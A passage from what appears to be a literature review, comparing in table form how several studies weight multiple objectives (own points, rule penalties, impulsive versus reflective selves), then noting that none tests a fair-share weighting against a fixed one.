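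| Tennant and colleagues | Two in the mixed version: own points and a penalty for breaking a rule | Fixed weight | Written by the designers | Not tested, since the aim was to train a model, not to predict people |
| Lu and colleagues | Two in the moral version: own points, and own points if the other player did the same | Fixed weight of one half on each | Written by the designers | Not tested, for the same reason |
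| Kleinberg and colleagues | Two: an impulsive self's and a reflective self's | The impulsive self acts first, and the reflective self decides the rest | Written by the theorists | Not tested on data |

None of these cases compares a fair-share weight with a fixed one. The driving study comes closest, but its weight changes with the driver's recent behavior. A fair-share model would have to predict that change from how much the driver had already given up.
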